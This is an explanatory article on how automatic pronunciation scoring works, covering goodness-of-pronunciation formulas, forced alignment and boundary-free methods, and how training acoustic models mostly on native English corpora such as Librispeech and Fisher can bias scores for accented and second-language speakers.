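# How Native-Speaker Training Data Biases the Automatic Scoring of Accented and Non-Native Speech

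## Pronunciation scoring and the speech its models learn from

Automatic pronunciation scoring uses software to judge how well a person says the words of a language, usually an L2 (a language learned after the first, or L1). Language apps use it to flag individual sounds as wrong, and tests of spoken English use related software to mark whole answers. The software usually relies on a model trained on many hours of recorded speech. For English, most of that speech appears to come from people who grew up speaking the language, which raises the question of how this affects everyone else's scores.

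A learner whose first language is Mandarin reads "The zoo opens at nine" into a pronunciation app. The app already has the text, so it doesn't have to work out which words she said. It looks them up in a pronouncing dictionary and lists the phones, or individual speech sounds, that the sentence should contain. For "zoo", these are Z and the vowel UW, in the letter code that speech engineers use. An acoustic model then takes the recording in short slices, typically a hundred a second, and computes the probability of every English phone for each slice. The program uses these probabilities, called phone posteriors, to find where each expected phone begins and ends, a step called forced alignment. It then computes a goodness of pronunciation (GOP) score for each phone, which is high when the model gave the expected phone a high probability over its stretch of sound. Finally, the program converts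 this score into something a learner can read, such as a mark out of 100 or a letter in red.

Suppose she says something closer to "de soo". For the first sound of "zoo", the model might give S a probability of 0.7 and Z 0.2 (the figures are invented), and the app turns the Z red. Most teachers would agree. But suppose she also says "nine" with a vowel slightly different from those in the training recordings, and the same teachers would accept it. The probability of the expected vowel may drop there too, and the app scores her using only that probability.

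### Recognising speech and scoring it

Engineers developed acoustic models mostly for speech recognition rather than pronunciation scoring. In speech recognition, the program has to work out which words were spoken, so a good recogniser writes "zoo" whether the speaker produces a Z, an S or something in between. Engineers usually measure a recogniser by its word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken.

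Pronunciation scoring starts from known words and assesses how they were said. *Putting accent in its place* (Derwing and Munro, 2008) describes accent as either a difference of region or class, or the influence of a speaker's first language on the sounds of a second. Both kinds make speech recognition harder, and the better the recogniser, the less they affect its output. A scoring program has to detect some of this variation, such as a learner pronouncing Z as S, but ignore some of it, or it will mark people down for coming from Glasgow or Delhi. The same change to a model can therefore help recognition and hurt scoring. Training a model to accept "soo" as a pronunciation of "zoo" improves its transcripts, but may remove the evidence that the learner mispronounced the Z.

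### Librispeech and Fisher

Two collections of English recordings are often used as training material. One is Librispeech, which consists of audiobooks read by volunteers for LibriVox, a project that records out-of-copyright books. Panayotov, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Librispeech*, put its size at about 1,000 hours. The exact figures are 982 hours and 2,484 speakers, which also appear in *LibriTTS* (2019), a paper on a later corpus made from the same material. About 960 of the hours are for training. The recordings are all read speech, with a near-even balance of men and women.

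The accents in Librispeech are harder to establish. Panayotov and colleagues wanted part of the corpus to have cleaner sound and accents closer to US English, so they ran a recogniser trained on an older corpus of read *Wall Street Journal* text over the audiobooks and ranked the speakers by word error rate. They labelled the better-recognised half "clean" and the rest "other". This procedure cannot separate an accent from a bad microphone, so an Ohioan with a noisy recording could land in "other" beside a reader from Mumbai with excellent equipment. In his notes to the corpus, in the copy on Hugging Face, Panayotov writes that he got the classification by "very crude automated means" and warns users not to rely on it. The file on the readers gives their gender and minutes of audio, but not their accent or L1. The "other" speakers supply more than half of the training hours, so Librispeech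 probably holds a fair amount of speech that is not standard American.

Researchers who call Librispeech "native" are therefore making a reasonable guess. *ASR4REAL* (Riviere, Copet and Synnaeve, 2021) treats it as the reference dataset of a field whose public data lean heavily towards clean reading by native US speakers. *English Accent Accuracy Analysis in a State-of-the-Art Automatic Speech Recognition System* (Cámbara, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a count. Using an accent table on LibriVox's wiki, it reports 48 speakers from the United States and Canada, 26 from the United Kingdom, and one or two each from countries such as India and the Philippines. That is a small sample of LibriVox readers compared with the 2,484 in Librispeech, and a North American accent does not prove that English is a speaker's first language.

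Trained systems show a similar pattern in their errors. Cámbara and colleagues tested a recogniser trained on 44,500 hours of LibriVox English. It did best on American and Canadian voices, followed closely by Irish, English and New Zealand ones, and its word error rate was up to ten percentage points higher for more distant accents, including Asian ones. Riviere and colleagues tested ten systems on recordings of people with many different L1s reading the same text. One system, trained only on Librispeech, had a median word error rate of 2.5% on Librispeech's clean test set. On the new recordings, its rate ranged from 4.8% for the best accent group to 13.7% for the worst. All ten systems did best on native speakers of English. This is what one would expect if the training voices were mostly native, though L2 readers may also stumble more, which would raise the error rate on its own.

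The Fisher corpus consists of telephone conversations between strangers. The Linguistic Data Consortium, an archive of speech and text at the University of Pennsylvania, began collecting it in December 2002 for a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. A computer called volunteers at times they had chosen, connected two of them, announced the day's topic and recorded for up to ten minutes. Cieri, Miller and Walker (2004), in *The Fisher Corpus*, report 16,454 calls totalling 2,742 hours in just over eleven months. Cieri, Graff and colleagues (2004), in *Fisher English Training Speech Part 1 Speech*, list a smaller published set of 11,699 conversations, about 1,960 hours, from 6,813 women and 5,104 men.

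Fisher comes with much better information about its speakers. The collectors recruited primarily from the four major dialect regions of the United States (North, Midland, South and West), but also admitted Canadians, speakers of other national varieties and L2 speakers. According to the notes in the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Fisher English Training Transcript Data, Part 1* (2004), staff listened to at least two stretches of every call and marked each voice as a native speaker of American English or not, so anyone with the corpus can count how many were marked native. The label doesn't distinguish a Scot from someone who learned English at twenty. There is better evidence that the speakers are mainly native for Fisher than for Librispeech, although the recruiting plan prioritized American speakers over native speakers.

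### Why developers chose them

Fisher and Librispeech are both large and already transcribed. Careful transcription of telephone talk took about twenty hours of work for each hour of speech, and at that rate Fisher would have needed more than 100,000 hours of labour. The Fisher team accepted rougher transcripts that took six hours per hour of speech, and early trials suggested that recognisers learned just as well from them. Librispeech's transcripts come from the text of the books being read. The corpus is free, its licence allows commercial use, and OpenSLR, which distributes it, links to acoustic models already trained on it. Panayotov and colleagues found that models trained on Librispeech made fewer errors on the *Wall Street Journal* test sets than models trained on *Wall Street Journal* recordings. A small company that wants to build a pronunciation app can start from Librispeech and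 these models in an afternoon. No free collection of learner speech is close to the size of either corpus.

Pronunciation scoring adds its own reason to train on native speech, because the GOP method compares a learner with a standard, and the acoustic model is that standard. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues state in *speechocean762* that the method requires a model trained on native speech, and they build theirs with the Librispeech recipe in Kaldi, a free speech recognition toolkit. A developer who follows them treats the native training data as a feature. Whether it is also a source of unfairness depends on which departures from the standard should lower a learner's score.

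### The speech of the learners

Much of the published research on scoring uses two other corpora for testing, both small. Speechocean762, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2021, has 5,000 utterances from 250 learners whose L1 is Mandarin, half of them children. Each learner read 20 sentences of everyday English into a mobile phone in a quiet room, for about six hours of speech in all. Five experts scored every utterance independently. Each phone (speech sound) gets 2 if correct, 1 if heavily accented and 0 if wrong or missing. Words get marks for accuracy and stress, and sentences for accuracy, completeness, fluency and prosody (intonation and rhythm).

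The experts also had to decide what counted as correct. Chinese schools often teach the British vowel in "fast", while other learners pick up the American one, and a system that accepted only the British vowel would mark down the American one. So for each word, the five experts voted on which accepted pronunciation the learner was aiming for, then scored against it.

*L2-ARCTIC* (Zhao, Sonsaat and colleagues, 2018) began with ten students at Iowa State University. Texas A&M University, which hosts the corpus, now lists 24 speakers and 27.1 hours of speech. There are four native speakers each of Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish, Arabic and Vietnamese. Most of them read the same 1,132 sentences. Annotators checked about 150 sentences per speaker by hand, 3,599 in total, and tagged 14,098 substituted phones, 3,420 missing ones and 1,092 extra ones. Both errors in "de soo", D for the first sound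 of "the" and S for Z, are among the most common substitutions.

Those tags mark departures from standard American English. R was among the sounds most often tagged as deleted in the first release, nearly always away from the start of a word, as in "car" or "farm", where a London newsreader would also drop it. Annotators also tagged the Hindi speakers for saying V for W and T for TH, although Zhao and colleagues themselves describe educated Indian English as a stable variety and its speakers as having native-like fluency. A scoring system that agreed perfectly with these annotations would therefore penalise some speakers for a regional norm.

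Both corpora also limit what tests can show about accent. Speechocean762 has a single L1, so researchers can't use it alone to test whether a system treats Mandarin speakers worse than Spanish speakers. L2-ARCTIC covers six L1s but has only four speakers of each, so one unusual voice can be mistaken for a trait of the whole group. Neither corpus includes native speakers for comparison.

Both teams published a first test of the GOP method on their data, using an acoustic model trained on Librispeech. Zhao and colleagues looked for substituted phones, which made up 10.7% of their test material. At the setting where false alarms equaled misses, 29% of the phones the system flagged were real errors, and it caught 29% of the real errors. On speechocean762, the plain GOP value correlated at only 0.25 with the experts' phone scores, and a more elaborate version reached 0.45. These results are weak,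 but they don't show that accent is the cause, because neither team tried a second acoustic model trained on different speech.

### Accented, hard to follow, misunderstood

Teachers and examiners also want more than one thing from a score. Since the 1990s, researchers on L2 speech have separated accentedness (how foreign the speech sounds), comprehensibility (how easy it feels to understand) and intelligibility (how much of it the listener actually understands). Suppose a listener hears the learner at the zoo say "De soo opens at nine" and writes down "The zoo opens at nine". He has every word right, so the sentence is fully intelligible. He may say that he needed a moment to understand "soo", which makes the sentence slightly less comprehensible. When asked about her accent, he calls it strong.

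*Foreign accent, comprehensibility and intelligibility, redux* restates the main result of Munro and Derwing's 1995 study, which used both listeners' ratings and written transcriptions. Accent, comprehensibility and intelligibility are related but partly independent, and heavily accented speech can still be highly intelligible. Munro and Derwing's 1999 summary of the same work, *Foreign Accent, Comprehensibility, and Intelligibility in the Speech of Second Language Learners*, adds that errors of prosody seemed to damage intelligibility more than errors in single phones, which are the errors that GOP measures. *Portraying accent stereotyping by second language speakers* also found that Mandarin speakers' English was highly intelligible despite a strong accent, but standard American speech was still more intelligible and comprehensible.

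An examiner's accent can also cause misunderstanding. Tavakoli and Cooke (2024), in *Comprehensibility in language assessment*, describe an examiner who asked a candidate whether success depends more on hard work or good luck. In his variety of English, "luck" sounds like most people's "look". The candidate had been talking about a celebrity's appearance, so she answered about beauty. He grew irritated as he repeated the question with the same vowel, and finally moved on.

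The marking scheme of speechocean762 mixes accentedness and intelligibility. A phone loses a point for a heavy accent, even if nobody would mishear it. A whole sentence gets 5 or 6 out of 10 for accuracy if it has many mispronunciations but is "still understandable", and the lowest marks go to sentences that the experts could not understand at all. The same five experts scored the same recordings, but a system trained on their phone scores learns partly about accentedness, while one trained on their sentence scores learns partly about intelligibility.

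## How a phone's probability becomes a pronunciation score

Human judges can weigh a learner's accent against how easily they understand her. A scoring program calculates a score only from its acoustic model's probabilities, in a fixed series of steps. Native speech can influence the score at four points: the acoustic model, the pronouncing dictionary, the alignment and the threshold.

### From sound to phones

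The acoustic model works on short, overlapping slices of sound called frames. A frame is commonly 25 milliseconds long and starts 10 milliseconds after the previous one. For each frame, the program computes a small set of numbers that describe how the sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies. The system in the 2022 paper *Improving Non-native Word-level Pronunciation Scoring with Phone-level Mixup Data Augmentation* uses 39 of them. The program computes these numbers with a fixed formula, so the accents in the training data have no influence at this stage.

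The acoustic model then computes the phone posteriors, which add up to 1 in each frame. The voices in the training data affect which sounds get a high probability for the vowel of "ship." The standard reference for GOP is Witt and Young's *Phone-level pronunciation scoring and assessment for interactive language learning* (2000). They measured learners against native speakers, so they trained their model on WSJCAM0, a corpus of British English. They also noted that non-native speakers produce the same phones with different vocal resonances, which can lead a model trained on native speech to recognise the wrong phone.

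The expected phones depend on the dictionary, and the CMU dictionary, which is commonly used for English, lists North American pronunciations. Wong and Chen (2026), in *Goodness-of-pronunciation without phoneme time alignment*, find that it lists up to six variants per word, and warn that these may not cover what non-native speakers say. If a learner's pronunciation isn't listed, the program scores her against one she may not have been aiming for. *LLMersion* (2026) presents a home-study tool that uses no dictionary. It runs its phone recogniser on a synthetic American voice reading the same text and takes the output as the expected phones, so the reference is still American. The tool also treats some variants as equal, such as the two ways of saying the T in "water", so that learners don't lose marks for them.

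For "ship", forced alignment has to divide the frames among SH, the vowel IH and P, in that order. An efficient search finds the most probable division under the model. Every frame must be assigned to one of these sounds, so if a learner says "shippu", the extra vowel may end up inside the P. The aligner is often a separate, simpler model, also usually trained on native speech. For example, Cao, Fan and colleagues (2025) took the boundaries in *Segmentation-Free Goodness of Pronunciation* from a model trained on 100 hours of Librispeech. In *Analysis of forced aligner performance on L2 English speech*, Williams, Foulkes and Hughes tested an aligner trained on native American speech and warn that such tools can introduce errors and biases at this early step.

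### Witt and Young's formula

Once the program knows which frames belong to a phone p, it can compute how well they fit. Witt and Young defined the score as

GOP(p) = |log P(p | O)| / N

where O is the stretch of sound that the aligner assigned to p, N is its length in frames, and P(p | O) is the phone posterior for the whole stretch. The acoustic models of the time were hidden Markov models, which represent a phone as a few states in a fixed order. They didn't produce posteriors directly. They gave a likelihood, P(O | p), which is how probable that sound would be if the speaker were saying p. Bayes' rule converts one into the other by dividing the likelihood of p by the sum of the likelihoods of all phones, each weighted by how common the phone is. Witt and Young assumed that all phones are equally common and replaced the sum with its largest term:

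GOP(p) ≈ |log [ P(O | p) / max P(O | q) ]| / N

with q running over all phones. If the expected phone fits best, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. The better some other phone fits, the higher the score, so in this version a high score means a bad pronunciation. Later versions usually drop the absolute value. Zero is then still the best possible score, but worse pronunciations get negative ones. The ratio also helps with practical problems such as a muffled microphone, which lowers the likelihood of every phone and so partly cancels out.

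The denominator comes from a second pass over the recording, in which any phone may follow any other. Witt and Young used this method because a mispronounced sound may not fill the same frames as the expected one. The expected phone may therefore be compared with parts of more than one phone.

Witt and Young tested their Goodness of Pronunciation (GOP) method on ten intermediate learners whose first languages were Latin American Spanish, Italian, Japanese and Korean. Six phoneticians marked a shared set of sentences for errors. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the phoneticians agreed with one another at 0.47 about where the errors were. The basic GOP score also agreed with them at 0.47, after Witt and Young excluded two learners marked by an unusually lenient judge. It did less well at identifying which phones learners mispronounced most often, correlating with the phoneticians at about 0.6,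 while they correlated with one another at 0.78. All six phoneticians were native speakers of British English, so the test measured agreement with British listeners.

### The neural version, worked through for "ship"

Neural networks output posteriors directly, which simplifies the calculation. The program takes the logarithm of the phone's posterior in each aligned frame and averages the results, which gives the log phone posterior, or LPP:

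LPP(p) = (1/N) × the sum of log P(p | frame) over the N frames

Some systems use this average as the score. Wong and Chen use a common variant, which they trace to work by Hu, Qian, Soong and Wang in 2015. It measures the margin between the expected phone and the likeliest one:

GOP(p) = LPP(p) − max LPP(q)

Suppose a native speaker and a learner both read the word "ship", and the aligner assigns three frames to the vowel. The posteriors below are invented.

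| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | LPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker, vowel of "ship" | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.228 |
| Learner, vowel of "ship" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.938 |
| Learner, vowel of "sheep" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.707 |

For the native speaker, the expected vowel is also the most likely phone, so GOP is 0. For the learner, the most likely phone is the vowel of "sheep", and GOP is −0.938 + 0.707 = −0.231. Converted back from logarithms, this score means the model gave the expected vowel about four-fifths the probability of the "sheep" vowel. If the threshold is −0.2, the app flags her vowel.

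The margin depends on how the formula chooses the rival phone. In the third frame, the learner's expected vowel was the most likely phone. A variant that picks the best rival separately in every frame would give her −0.305, so a threshold tuned for one variant doesn't carry over to another. Some differences also change LPP without changing the margin. Suppose a learner's vowel gets a posterior of only 0.4 in every frame, but no other phone gets more than 0.2. Her margin is 0, the same as the native speaker's, while her LPP is −0.916 against −0.228. A system that scores by LPP penalises her whenever the model gives the expected phone a lower probability, while one that scores by the margin does so only when another phone is more probable.

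### Thresholds and averages

With a threshold of −0.25 instead of −0.2, the same learner would pass. Developers usually set the threshold using a small set of human-marked recordings, which is the fourth point where native speech can enter. Witt and Young tried thresholds based on native speakers' scores and thresholds based on how often their judges rejected each phone. The thresholds based on the judges worked best, but the judges were also native speakers.

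The best cut-off for rejecting a phone can depend as much on the human marker as on the speech. Witt and Young looked for the cut-off that best matched the human marks for each of ten learners. It fell between 4 and 5 for eight of them, but was 7, which rejects far fewer phones, for the two whom the lenient judge had marked.

To score a word, a program can average the scores of its phones. If the SH and P of the learner's "ship" both get 0, the word gets −0.077 and would pass a word-level threshold of −0.2. A sentence average dilutes one bad vowel even further. Averaging reduces errors that go in both directions, since some of them cancel out, but it can't remove an error that always goes the same way. If the model gives a learner's vowel a low probability every time she says it, her average stays low however much she reads.

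Many newer systems feed the GOP values, along with other measurements, into a second model that learns to predict human marks, instead of averaging them. Wong and Chen built one for the Mandarin speakers in speechocean762. Its sentence scores correlated with the experts' at 0.753. When they removed the GOP values and other features computed from phone posteriors, the correlation fell only to 0.709. Most of the model's accuracy came from timing, pitch and features from a network pre-trained on many languages, so in a system like this, bias in the phone posteriors may affect the sentence score less than the feedback for single phones.

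### When the boundaries are wrong

GOP treats the boundaries from forced alignment as certain. Suppose the aligner places the native speaker's vowel 20 milliseconds too late, so the segment contains one frame of vowel and two frames of P. In the P frames, the model gives P a posterior of 0.9 and the vowel 0.05. In the remaining vowel frame, it gives P 0.01. The vowel's LPP drops to −2.032 and P's LPP is −1.605, so GOP becomes −0.427 and the app flags a correctly pronounced vowel.

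A misplaced boundary can also hide a pronunciation problem. If the learner's segment runs one frame too long, into a P frame where the vowel of "ship" gets 0.05 and that of "sheep" gets 0.02, the averages become −1.452 and −1.508. The expected vowel now has the higher average, so her score rises to 0. According to Witt and Young, real vowels usually last 6 to 20 frames, so one extra frame would matter less than it does here, though many consonants are much shorter.

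Mathad, Mahr and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Forced-Alignment Errors on Automatic Pronunciation Evaluation*, measured how much alignment errors affect GOP. They used recordings of 42 typically developing American children aged 3 to 6 and 60 children with cleft palate aged 5 to 7. Using the same posteriors from a model trained on Librispeech, they computed GOP once with automatic boundaries and once with boundaries corrected by hand. The automatic boundaries were off by an average of 34 milliseconds for the typically developing children and 53 for the children with cleft palate.

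They then tried to predict each child's automatic score. Among the typically developing children, the score from the corrected boundaries explained 98.7% of the variation, and adding the size of the alignment errors raised this only to 98.8%. The size of the errors alone explained 47%, probably because children who speak less clearly get both worse boundaries and lower scores. Alignment errors made a clearer but still small difference for the vowels and nasals of the children with cleft palate.

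This is good evidence that alignment errors don't much change which children score higher than others. But the analysis used averages per child, where many errors cancel out, and none of the children were learning English as a second language. Automatic boundaries could also have lowered every child's score by a similar amount without making the prediction any worse.

Kadambi, Mahr and colleagues looked at single phones in *How Does Alignment Error Affect Automated Pronunciation Scoring in Children's Speech?* (2024), again with 42 native-speaking American children and a Librispeech model. Alignment error was the best predictor of the gap between the hand-aligned and automatic scores, with a moderate effect. Automatic boundaries sometimes raised the score by cutting off the edges of a phone, where it blends into its neighbours and fits the model less well. The two sets of scores were nearly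 identical when averaged over each child's speech, but the researchers had removed the 2.2% of phones with the most extreme boundary errors, which are the ones most likely to produce a wrong flag.

An L2 learner who gets feedback on one vowel doesn't benefit from averaging. Her speech may also be harder to align, since aligners learn from correct pronunciations. *A Native-Reference Phone-Class Geometry for Second-Language Pronunciation Analysis* (2026) points out that alignment is even harder when she speaks freely, because the program has to guess the text first.

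In *Subphonetic Acoustic Modeling via Optimal Transport for Pronunciation Assessment*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on L2 speech. They started with a scoring system for speechocean762 whose phone scores correlated with the experts' at 0.612. Keeping its posteriors but taking the boundaries from another model cut the correlation to about 0.30, and keeping its boundaries but swapping the posteriors did similar damage. The new boundaries worked well with posteriors from their own model, so the drop doesn't mean that they were bad. The results suggest that a developer can't replace one part of the chain, for example to add a fairer acoustic model, and expect the rest to work as before.

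### Scoring without fixed boundaries

Many recent recognisers learn with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which trains a model on the order of the phones but not their timing. In each frame, the model can output a "blank" instead of a phone. CTC models tend to give each phone one short spike of probability and fill the remaining frames with blanks. In one model that Cao and colleagues trained, the blank received 89% of the probability on average. If the boundaries from a separate aligner miss the spike, a well-pronounced phone gets a bad score.

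Cao and colleagues tested two ways around this on recordings of children aged 6 to 11. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen mispronounced phone gets a worse score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With boundaries from a separate aligner, their CTC model reached 0.824. Taking the boundaries from the CTC model itself raised the AUC to 0.909.

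The other way does without boundaries. For the vowel of "ship", the score becomes

GOP = log [ P(SH IH P | recording) / P(SH ? P | recording) ]

where the question mark stands for any single phone or none. Each probability adds up all the ways of laying the sequence over the frames, so the program never has to choose one. Suppose the total is 0.3 for the vowel of "ship", 0.5 for that of "sheep" and 0.1 for everything else together. The score is then log(0.3/0.9), or −1.10. This version reached an AUC of 0.914, only slightly better than using the model's own boundaries.

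On speechocean762, conventional GOP correlated with the experts' phone scores at 0.361, the first boundary-free version (2024) at 0.433, and the 2025 version at 0.450. When combined with a trained scoring model, conventional features reached 0.605, the 2024 version 0.618, and the 2025 version 0.648. Much of the gain seems to come from CTC training rather than from dropping the boundaries. When Cao and colleagues applied the boundary-free formula to the same pre-trained network, trained frame by frame instead, the correlation was at most 0.332, below conventional GOP.

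The method also has weaknesses. It treats every possible position of a phone as equally likely in advance, which is convenient but isn't true of real speech. Allowing for extra phones in the gap lowered the AUC from 0.914 to 0.859, although detecting them counted for little in the test. Cao and colleagues trained their phone recognition models on Librispeech, so the new formula still compares learners mainly with the readers of LibriVox.

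*Enhancing GOP in CTC-Based Mispronunciation Detection with Phonological Knowledge* (Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) tested boundary-free scoring on the English of Dutch secondary school pupils. With forced alignment, the system caught 93% of the errors, but only 17% of the phones it flagged were errors. The best boundary-free version caught 83%, and half of the phones it flagged were errors. The size of this improvement is hard to trust, because nobody had marked the pupils' real mistakes. The researchers created errors by changing the expected phones, so some of the "false" alarms may have been real mispronunciations. On speechocean762, which has human pronunciation scores, the share of correct flags rose only from 26% to 32%, and the share of errors caught fell from 61% to 56%.

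Boundary-free scoring can also be slow. In the simplest version, the program tries every other phone in every position, and also tries leaving each phone out. For "Would you like wine", with ten phones and an inventory of 39, Parikh and colleagues count 390 calculations. Their own model distinguishes 387 phones from many languages, so the same phrase would take 3,870. They cut the work by allowing only a few likely substitutions for each phone, such as D for the first sound of "the". With this limit, the best version caught 58% of the Dutch pupils' errors, down from 83%. A mistake that isn't on the list of substitutions may go uncorrected, and the list depends on what the people who write it know about speakers of the learner's first language.

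Wong and Chen used Whisper, a multilingual recogniser that outputs ordinary text without phones or reliable phone timings. They had it produce up to 200 candidate transcripts of each recording, converted the words to phones with a dictionary, and used the candidates' probabilities to estimate how likely each phone was at each position. The margin score from these estimates correlated with the experts' phone marks at 0.41, compared with 0.25 for a conventional model trained on Librispeech. The correlation fell to 0.28 when the dictionary listed one pronunciation per word instead of up to six.

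For whole sentences, the gain disappeared. The conventional system, with phone boundaries, reached 0.753. Keeping its features but letting a neural network work out which frames belonged to which phone gave 0.718. Using Whisper's features and restricting each phone to the frames of its own word gave 0.747, so rough word timings recovered most of the loss. On Tamil, for which Wong and Chen had only 220 hours of training speech, the Whisper system did better than the conventional one, with 0.629 against 0.547. But the Whisper system's evidence about phones comes entirely from words, so if a learner's vowel is slightly off and Whisper still writes the right word in every candidate, the vowel gets a perfect score.

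## How an accent shifts the probability, and in which direction

A phone posterior compares phones with one another. It is high when a sound fits the expected phone much better than it fits the rest. An accent can therefore lower it by bringing the sound closer to a rival phone, or raise it by taking the sound further from every rival. Bayes' rule shows how both happen:

P(p | x) = P(x | p) × P(p) / P(x)

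Here x is the sound and p is the expected phone. The likelihood P(x | p) is how often speakers in the training data produce x when they say p. The prior P(p) is how common p is in that data, and P(x) is how common the sound is, whichever phone the speaker meant. If the training speakers are native, all three terms describe native speech, and the learner supplies only x. A neural network estimates the posterior directly, without computing the right-hand side. But it learns from the same recordings, so a well-trained network should give nearly the same result as the formula, at least for sounds common in training.

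### Two vowels on one scale

A real system describes each frame with dozens of numbers, but one number is enough to show the effect. Suppose that native speakers' vowels in "sheep" form a bell curve centred on 0, and their vowels in "ship" form one centred on 2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the two vowels are equally common. At x, the height of the "ship" curve is proportional to exp(−(x − 2)²/2) and that of the "sheep" curve to exp(−x²/2). The equal priors cancel, and the posterior of the "ship" vowel simplifies to

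P(ship | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(x − 1)))

Now three people say "ship".

| Speaker | x | Distance from native centre | Height of "ship" curve | Posterior | Log posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical native speaker | 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Learner whose vowel is nearer "sheep" | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| Learner whose vowel is further from "sheep" | 3 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.98 | −0.02 |

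The vowel at 3 is the furthest from the native centre and the rarest in native speech, yet it gets the highest posterior. A program that flags any log posterior below −0.3 would flag the vowel at 1.2 and pass the one at 3. This is too harsh on the learner who said the vowel at 1.2 if a teacher would accept both vowels, and too lenient on the other learner if she would reject both.

The margin score gives all three speakers 0 because the vowel in "ship" is the more probable one each time, and the score falls only when a vowel drops below 1. So it is less harsh on the learner at 1.2, but it can't separate the learner at 3 from a native speaker.

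The prior can also lower a learner's score. Witt and Young assumed that all phones are equally common, but a network trained on ordinary speech learns how common each phone is along with how it sounds. If the "sheep" vowel were three times as common in the training data as the "ship" vowel, the posterior at 1.2 would drop from 0.60 to 0.33, and the same accent would also fail the margin test.

### Why speakers of one language shift together

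Learners with the same L1 tend to miss the native centre of a vowel in the same direction, so the effect doesn't cancel out across a group, as much of it would if they missed at random. *Modeling L1 Influence on L2 Pronunciation* (2025) attributes this tendency to mismatches between the two languages in their phones, syllable structures and permitted sound sequences, and adds that the effects often persist in advanced speakers. One of the theories it reviews, the Perceptual Assimilation Model, holds that learners interpret new sounds through the categories of their L1. Spanish, for instance, has one vowel where English has the two in "ship" and "sheep", so many Spanish speakers pronounce "ship" with a vowel closer to that of "sheep".

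Suppose each group's vowels scatter around its own centre as widely as the native speakers' do. Under the two curves, the "sheep" vowel is then the more probable one for 16% of the native speakers' attempts at "ship", 42% of the attempts in a group centred on 1.2, and 2% in a group centred on 3. A program with one cut-off for everyone would flag the three groups at very different rates, even if listeners understood them equally well.

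There is direct evidence that learners' sounds differ from native ones. *A Native-Reference Phone-Class Geometry for Second-Language Pronunciation Analysis* took four hours of Librispeech, averaged a speech network's internal values for each phone in its context, and measured how far learners' phones lay from these native averages. In free speech, the distance shrank as proficiency rose, with a correlation of −0.53. The choice of native corpus made only a modest difference. The number of words a learner said correlated with proficiency about as strongly (0.57), so part of the link between distance and proficiency may come from fluency. The correlation was weaker, at −0.34, for Japanese learners who read sentences aloud and were marked only on pronunciation. Unlike a posterior, a distance like this would put the vowels at 1.2 and 3 on the same side of the native speaker.

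### A worse sound with a better score

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *ASR-Free Pronunciation Assessment*, argued in general terms against scoring pronunciation by the posterior probability of the expected phone. They modelled the expected phone and a rival as two bell curves with variance 0.5 and centres a distance a apart. If a speaker's sound is shifted by δ from the centre of the expected phone, the posterior is 1/(1 + exp(−(a² + 2aδ))), which rises as the sound moves away from the rival. A non-native speaker can therefore get a better goodness-of-pronunciation (GOP) score than a native one.

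They trace the problem to a missing term. Bayes' rule in logarithms gives

log P(x | p) = log P(p | x) + log P(x) − log P(p)

The left-hand side falls as a sound moves away from the native centre in either direction. GOP keeps only the first term on the right and drops P(x), which is lower for unusual sounds. In the example above, P(x) at 3 is about half its value at 1.2.

But dropping P(x) also makes GOP less sensitive to a bad microphone, and P(x) is a poor score on its own. When Cheng and colleagues trained models of P(x) on native *Wall Street Journal* readings and applied them to Japanese learners of English, the correlations with human scores were −0.07 and −0.13, against 0.61 for GOP. They then trained a second model to predict the human scores from a compact description of each recording, and combining its output with GOP raised the correlation to 0.68. The gain fits their argument,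 but much of it could come from training the second model on 1,520 learner recordings with human scores, which GOP was not trained on. They also didn't count how often a real learner outscored a native speaker this way.

### Sounds unlike the training data

Neural networks lose the same information in their last step. The network computes a raw number, or logit, for each phone, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

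P(p | x) = exp(logit of p) / sum of exp(logit of q) over all phones q

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If three phones have logits of 8, 5 and 3, the first gets a probability of 0.95. It also gets 0.95 if the logits are 2, −1 and −3, although the evidence for every phone is much weaker. The probabilities must also add up to 1 over the phones of English, even when the sound is none of them.

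As a result, networks can become very confident about unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied a common type of network whose output is made of straight-line pieces. They proved that scaling up almost any input far enough pushes the probability of one class towards 1. Far from the training data, the network stays on a single straight piece, so the gap between the top logit and the others grows without limit. The gap also grows without limit in the two-vowel example. It equals 2(x − 1), so a vowel at 5 gets a posterior of 0.9997, although native speakers who say "ship" produce it 90 times less often than the vowel at 2.

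The theorem is limited as evidence about accents. It assumes that inputs can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. The proof also concerns inputs much farther from the training data than accented English is from native English. The effect also depends on the network's design. Hein and colleagues showed that networks which compare an input with stored training examples give nearly equal probabilities to all classes when the input is far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proved that adding one output class is enough to prevent the problem.

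The clearest measurements of overconfidence in speech recognition concern noise. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, found that in heavy noise, 10–20% of the word pieces Whisper wrote were wrong despite a confidence above 0.7. This figure can't be applied to learners, because noise removes information from the sound and an accent doesn't.

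Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment*, tried scoring without softmax. They modeled each phone with 32 bell curves and used the likelihood of the sound as its score, so an unusual sound scores badly whichever way it deviates. On three corpora of speakers with dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech, this did better than every other method they tried. On speechocean762 it roughly tied with the best softmax-type score, with a rank correlation of 0.539 against 0.536, and on L2-ARCTIC it was clearly worse, at 0.182 against 0.312.

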